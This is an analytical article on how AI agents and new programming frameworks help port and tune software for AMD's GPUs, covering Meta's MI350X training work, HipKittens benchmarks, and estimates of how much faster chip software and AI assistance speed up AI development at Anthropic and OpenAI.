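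SGLang's developers had planned this overlap for the first half of 2025. Shan and colleagues report that support for it in AMD's communication library reached SGLang only on 20 February 2026. Within days a maintainer asked AMD to withdraw the change because it had broken the project's tests. Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing to run attention and the experts on different kinds of hardware, including a new chip called the Groq 3 LPX.

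Agents may help Nvidia more than AMD with systems that take many GPUs to test, because AMD's developers have far fewer GPUs. Some combinations of optimisations still fail on AMD's chips, although AMD's release-day recipe for MiniMax M3 shows that the company can catch up on particular models.

Chip companies disagree about what the growth of inference means for CUDA. Marshall Choy, of the Korean chip start-up Rebellions, told Business Insider that CUDA no longer decides who wins in inference, because buyers care more about running models profitably and can use open-source software. Nvidia replied that inference and agents increase the need to optimise hardware and software together. Choy is probably right that fewer customers need CUDA as a programming language, but that doesn't give them a rival system that works as well as Nvidia's across 72 GPUs.

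### HipKittens: shorter kernels

Programming frameworks, like agents, can make AMD's chips easier to program. HipKittens, the Stanford project that found Nvidia's scheduling techniques unsuitable for AMD, also produced a small C++ framework for writing AMD kernels. The programmer works with whole tiles of numbers, and the framework handles the memory patterns that suit AMD's hardware. The team had to work out some of the details behind those patterns because AMD's manual omits them.

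Hu and colleagues wrote the main attention kernels in about 500 lines each. On average they were faster than all of AMD's own versions, including those in hand-written assembly. For matrix multiplication, the central loop took fewer than 100 lines. Slides that Hu and colleagues presented in 2026 show how much the scheduling mattered:

| Chip and code | Thread groups that only load data | Thread groups that calculate | Tile of the result | Trillion operations per second |
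|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, HipKittens | 4 | 8 | 128 × 256 | 893 |
| MI355X, HipKittens | 4 | 12 | 192 × 256 | 1,278 |
| MI355X, HipKittens | 0 | 8 | 192 × 256 | 1,281 |
| MI355X, HipKittens | 0 | 8 | 256 × 256 | 1,605 |
| B200, ThunderKittens (Stanford's Nvidia version) | – | – | 256 × 256 | 1,538 |
| B200, CUTLASS | – | – | 256 × 256 | 1,570 |

On these AMD chips, a kernel can't transfer registers from the groups that load data to the groups that calculate, so the loading groups hold registers they barely use. That leaves room only for a smaller tile. With a 128 by 256 tile, each number loaded takes part in about 171 multiplications on average, compared with 256 for a 256 by 256 tile. The larger tile therefore needs much less data for the same work.

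The MI355X result is slightly faster than either B200 result, but AMD's chip has a higher advertised speed. HipKittens reached about 64% of that speed, while CUTLASS reached 71% of the B200's. Each test covers a single operation, and a company still needs all the other kernels in its model.

According to the slides, AMD's AITER and its version of the training library TransformerEngine use the work, so a small research team has influenced the software that AMD's customers install. At least two of the nine people credited are listed as AMD employees on Meta's paper. Short kernels are probably also easier for agents to change, so frameworks like this may make agents more useful.

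### Meta: fitting the models to the chip

Meta's engineers had the bigger job of using AMD's MI350X GPUs to train the models that rank posts and advertisements. These recommendation models combine enormous tables of information about users and items with many matrix multiplications of irregular sizes. Training them is harder than inference because the GPUs must exchange results constantly. Engineers also try many versions of each model, so they can't tune every job by hand.

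Zhang and colleagues began with AMD's tools for translating CUDA into HIP, then changed the software and the models. AMD's MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 180 for Nvidia's B200. For one model that ranks posts, they used the extra memory to process larger batches, store intermediate results instead of recalculating them, and keep more of the tables on the GPU. Those changes made training 1.26 times as fast. With faster kernels as well, training was 1.5 times as fast, so the kernels contributed a factor of about 1.19.

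For matrix multiplication, they used a program called Origami to choose the tile size. Engineers usually time many sizes in advance and store the winners, which is impractical for thousands of matrix shapes. Origami estimates the time as

*L* = ⌈*T* / *N*⌉ × *t*

where *T* is the number of tiles, *N* the number of compute units, and *t* the time for one tile. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. The MI350X has 256 compute units, so 256 tiles take one round. With 272 tiles, a second round is needed for the last 16, and 240 units sit idle while it runs. Origami looks for a size that avoids this, or splits the long sums so that idle units can help. It calculates *t* from the chip's arithmetic speed, memory speeds and caches. Its choices reached 93% of the performance of exhaustive tuning and took microseconds to make.

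RCCL, AMD's library for communication between GPUs, inherited a problem from Nvidia's NCCL, on which it is based. It sent some messages in 128-byte blocks, which AMD's chips split in two because their caches work in units of 64 bytes. The engineers replaced these with 64-byte blocks, each holding 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag to show that it had arrived. This doubled the speed of two common kinds of exchange and, together with other changes, took RCCL from half of NCCL's speed to within 10–15% of it.

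Agents did part of the work, repairing translated code that failed to compile, writing replacements for missing CUDA libraries, and tuning kernels using instructions based on the engineers' experience. In one attention kernel, many threads were updating the same values in memory, which is especially slow on AMD's chiplets. An agent recognised the pattern and changed the code so that the threads added up their results locally first. The kernel's time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the whole model trained 25% faster. The method succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of kernels the engineers tried, and they estimate that it cut development time by a factor of ten.

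Across ten production models, the MI350X averaged 101.2% of the B200's training speed with the same GPU count and batch sizes. Individual results ranged from 82% to 130%. Matrix multiplication still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on AMD's chip. The comparison favours AMD in one way, because Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts but limits its B200s to 750, below their usual 1,000, so they can be air-cooled. The result is a fair guide for Meta's data centres, but a company with normally powered B200s might find Nvidia ahead.

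Zhang and colleagues don't report how many hours the project took. The paper has 58 authors, 46 from Meta and 12 from AMD. If each spent six months on it, that would be 29 years of work, not counting anyone who wasn't an author. Some of the effort went into problems that better kernels couldn't fix. AMD's monitoring tools lagged behind Nvidia's, and the team had to find GPUs that occasionally corrupted results without crashing. The rate of failed training runs has more than halved from its peak but is still approaching that of Meta's Nvidia machines.

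The project is the best public evidence that a company can move demanding training work to AMD, and that agents help. But the move still took a lot of skill. The agents had expert instructions, real workloads to test on, and AMD's engineers available to help. Most buyers have none of these, and Anthropic is also unusual in having its own model and experience with several kinds of chip. A company that only runs popular open models in vLLM has much less to move, but it depends on AMD and vLLM's developers to keep those models working.

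Easier porting also helps AMD's other competitors. Meta applied the lesson about adding up results locally to its own MTIA chips and made similar kernels there about ten times as fast. Infinity, a software start-up, told Business Insider that its agents had built a CUDA-like system for the chip company D-Matrix in ten hours. Little public detail supports that claim, but if such work becomes routine, AMD will lose some of the advantage it gets from HIP's resemblance to CUDA.

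### What buyers have done

Meta has gone furthest in adopting AMD's GPUs. It began using the MI300X for inference in 2024 and has since deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, along with tens of thousands of MI350Xs for training. According to AMD, Meta plans to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware and is already testing Helios. Meta's engineers say the company chose the MI350X because its total cost is lower, even though Nvidia's B200 does more work per watt.

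Yet Meta hasn't replaced Nvidia. Tom's Hardware expects it to keep training its leading models on Nvidia's best systems and to use AMD's chips mainly for inference. Most of Meta's next-generation AMD order is for a custom chip with half the computing circuits and memory stacks of the MI455X. Shan and colleagues consider the custom chip poorly suited to large language models.

Microsoft has returned to AMD and, like OpenAI, will deploy Helios. Price is a large part of AMD's appeal to OpenAI and Meta. Both can receive AMD shares as they buy chips, and the analysts estimate that the shares could be worth about 105% of what the chips cost if AMD's share price reaches $600 and they buy enough chips. This makes it hard to tell how much software influenced either company's decision to buy from AMD. OpenAI signed in October 2025 and Meta in February 2026, before Anthropic had reported moving any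 models to AMD.

Of these orders, only Anthropic's, for up to 2 gigawatts, is known to have followed a port done mostly by an agent, the three-day bring-up on the MI355X. Even Anthropic is adding AMD to its other suppliers, and the deal came with an investment from AMD. Zyphra, a smaller laboratory, trained a 74-billion-parameter model entirely on MI300X chips (AMD, *Zyphra*, 2026), but it had to design its own training software.

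Mid-sized companies, for which cheaper porting should matter most, have not yet moved to AMD in visible numbers. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud gives AMD a way to reach customers who can't install Helios themselves. Mid-sized companies could rent a few machines there and have an agent try porting their software before committing. Few machines may be available at first, since Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Azure's MI455X racks.

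## Does AI that improves chip software speed up AI itself?

Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, thinks it does. In his August post about productivity, he called the partnership with Anthropic a "virtuous cycle" in which AI helps AMD build better infrastructure, which in turn makes better AI possible. AMD gave no figures for the effect.

For the cycle to work, Claude has to improve ROCm in ways that get more work out of the same chips. Anthropic then has to gain usable computing capacity from those improvements and build better models with it. Finally, those models have to be better at improving ROCm. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

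### From faster kernels to better models

Claude can clearly write fast kernels for AMD's chips, but there's little public evidence that it has made ROCm faster for AMD's customers. Anthropic may not need ROCm to improve, because kernels Claude writes for Anthropic's private software can speed up that software without any change to ROCm. Claude could therefore speed up Anthropic's own AI development even if AMD's other customers saw no benefit, and outsiders would see very little of this.

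A faster kernel speeds up a job only in proportion to the time that kernel takes, and much of an agent's work doesn't run on GPUs. Papermaster wrote that agents create roughly four times as much work for ordinary processors (CPUs) as a traditional AI query. Suppose a coding agent spends ten minutes compiling and testing on CPUs and one minute generating text on the GPU. Doubling the GPU's speed would cut the job from 11 minutes to 10.5.

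The machines also have to keep running. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude's part in the company's own work, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. A repair like this can be worth more than a faster kernel, since a chip does no useful work while its job keeps crashing.

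For now, Anthropic's AMD chips probably do little to speed up AI development. The first gigawatt of Helios racks is due to start arriving in 2027, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many MI355X GPUs it uses. Anthropic could also use any extra capacity to serve customers, which would bring in money for more chips later but wouldn't directly improve the next model.

People disagree about how much models improve when researchers get more computing power. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at GPU engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments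 much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". The two views are partly compatible, because a laboratory could steadily improve what its models already do without producing a new kind of model.

There is good evidence that newer models are better at tuning code, which the last step requires. But as the code gets closer to the hardware's limit, there is less left to gain.

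### What a 30% speedup might be worth

Suppose AMD chips supply 20% of a laboratory's computing and better software makes them 30% faster. The other 80% doesn't change, so the laboratory's total computing rises by 6% (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.06).

Researchers are also constantly finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes to gain 6% is

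365 × ln(1.06) / ln(6) ≈ 12 days

The faster AMD software would therefore put the laboratory about 12 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been, assuming that the extra computing goes into developing models. The lead would stay at about 12 days unless the software improved again. If algorithms were improving twice as fast, the same 6% would put the laboratory only about six days ahead.

Other assumptions give larger effects:

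| Change | Total computing | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chips are 20% of computing and become 30% faster | +6% | 12 days |
| AMD chips are 50% of computing and become 30% faster | +15% | 28 days |
| AMD chips are 20% of computing and become twice as fast | +20% | 37 days |
| AMD chips go from unused to 20% of the new total | +25% | 45 days |
| The same unused chips also become 30% faster | +32.5% | 57 days |

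Making unused chips usable has a much larger effect than tuning chips that already work. A lab that can't buy enough Nvidia chips, and can't run its models on AMD's, gains the full capacity of every AMD chip once Claude has ported the software. Claude's three-day port to the MI355X may therefore have mattered more to Anthropic than any later tuning will. If people had taken six months to do it, Anthropic could have lost that much use of whatever AMD chips it had.

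How much of this is a real gain depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic could have spent the same money on Google's or Nvidia's chips, it gains only the difference in value between those chips and AMD's. And if Anthropic hadn't ordered the AMD chips, OpenAI or Meta might have. AI development as a whole speeds up only to the extent that the chips would otherwise have stood idle or AMD would have made fewer.

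The feedback in the basic example is weak. Engineers would have a version of Claude about 12 days more advanced for the next round of tuning, which is unlikely to make much difference. The hardware also limits the gains. If AMD's software had started at 60% of what the chips could do, tuning could make them at most 1.67 times as fast. With AMD chips supplying 20% of the laboratory's computing, that would add at most 13% to the total, or less than four weeks of progress.

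Running agents is the part of the cycle that could benefit soonest from a faster chip. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000, based on the prices it charges customers. If faster kernels let the same chips generate 30% more text, researchers could run more agents without waiting for the next model. In a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing to keep the best coding agents. That is five times the 6% in the example, so the agents' quality probably matters far more to researchers than a modest increase in computing.

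### A 52-fold speedup and a 25% success rate

*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

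Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. A laboratory is unlikely to run its largest training jobs on code that could run 52 times as fast. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is more informative than the 52 alone, because it shows that Claude got much better at this kind of work within a year.

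OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports numbers that look much less impressive, for research tasks that its staff handed to agents. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Across all kinds of tasks, the estimate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

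The two companies' results are compatible because a speedup and a success rate measure different things. Anthropic's test has a clear goal, a fixed check and a small program that Claude can rerun any number of times. OpenAI's serving tasks came from real work, where an agent may have to navigate a large codebase and coordinate several machines. OpenAI's success rate counts only tasks that agents complete without human intervention, while a partial improvement still raises the score in Anthropic's test. The companies also tested different models, and OpenAI's engineers may have given agents harder jobs in serving than in monitoring.

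AMD has both kinds of work. Tuning one kernel against fixed tests resembles Anthropic's exercise, and agents should do very well at it. Getting a new model to run reliably across a Helios rack is closer to OpenAI's serving tasks, where a 25% success rate can still save time. If agents finish 25 of 100 jobs that would each take a person three hours, they save 75 hours. If someone has to spend half an hour checking each of the 100 results, the net saving is 25 hours, plus whatever the engineers can reuse from the unfinished attempts.

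The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap between tests and real work. He compared estimates of how long a task, measured in human working time, agents can complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios may be unreliable, because Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence and because workers choose tasks to delegate differently from how designers choose tasks for benchmarks. But the finding that agents do better on benchmarks than in real work is consistent with the contrast between the 52-fold speedup and the 25% success rate.

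### How much faster AI development has become

Anthropic's other figures show heavy use of Claude but don't measure faster progress directly. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code.

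METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

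The estimate is uncertain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusions.

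Even so, the comparison with the AMD example is useful. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about 330 extra days of progress, and AI assistance would account for roughly 260 of them, compared with 12 days in the example. The two calculations measure progress differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If better chip software had been a major cause, training compute would probably have grown faster, because faster kernels let the same chips do more calculations. Chip software may still have helped in ways this finding doesn't cover, such as by making agents cheaper to run. But Anthropic seems to have sped up mainly because Claude helps with research and engineering in general, and that would have happened without AMD.

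Some researchers expect this wider cycle to become very strong. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument is about AI doing AI research as a whole, and faster AMD software would add only a little computing power to that cycle. Whether the cycle compounds depends mostly on other factors, such as how well agents choose experiments.

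### Claude and Anthropic's own chip

Anthropic is also applying Claude to hardware, and success there could raise the limit that hardware places on software. On 5 August 2026, it confirmed it was developing a custom AI chip. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that Anthropic will design the chip and its future models together, which should avoid mismatches such as paying for more memory than a model needs.

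According to a job advertisement, Anthropic wants to build simulated environments in which Claude can learn verification, the work of checking that a chip design behaves correctly. The advertisement emphasises formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has certain properties in every possible case. Ordinary simulation can't cover every case even for small circuits. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. Formal verification suits an agent because a computer can check the proofs. It matters more than testing a kernel because nobody can patch a wrongly designed circuit after manufacture.

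Anthropic has since promoted this work to investors, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. No public results yet show how much of the chip Claude has designed or how the chip compares with AMD's.

OpenAI has published more, including a report on chip design released on 18 November, the same day as its figures on research tasks. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), OpenAI's models proposed changes to Jalapeño, the company's own inference chip, that made the circuits of its vector unit about 13% smaller and those of its matrix unit about 10% smaller. Engineers confirmed the improvements on finished chips. The whole chip shrinks by a smaller percentage.

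OpenAI's models have also rewritten the code that describes some of the main circuit blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, improving a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. According to 凤凰网, that figure is the best result for individual blocks, though the headline of Ferreira's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (2026) applies it to the GPU's design. OpenAI wrote that the work took less than five months, when it would normally take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions.

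This is a more concrete example of AI improving AMD's infrastructure than anything AMD has published about Claude and ROCm, but it takes much longer to have an effect. Anthropic can use a better kernel the same day, but it has to wait for AMD to manufacture, test and deliver a better chip, and then someone has to write software for it.
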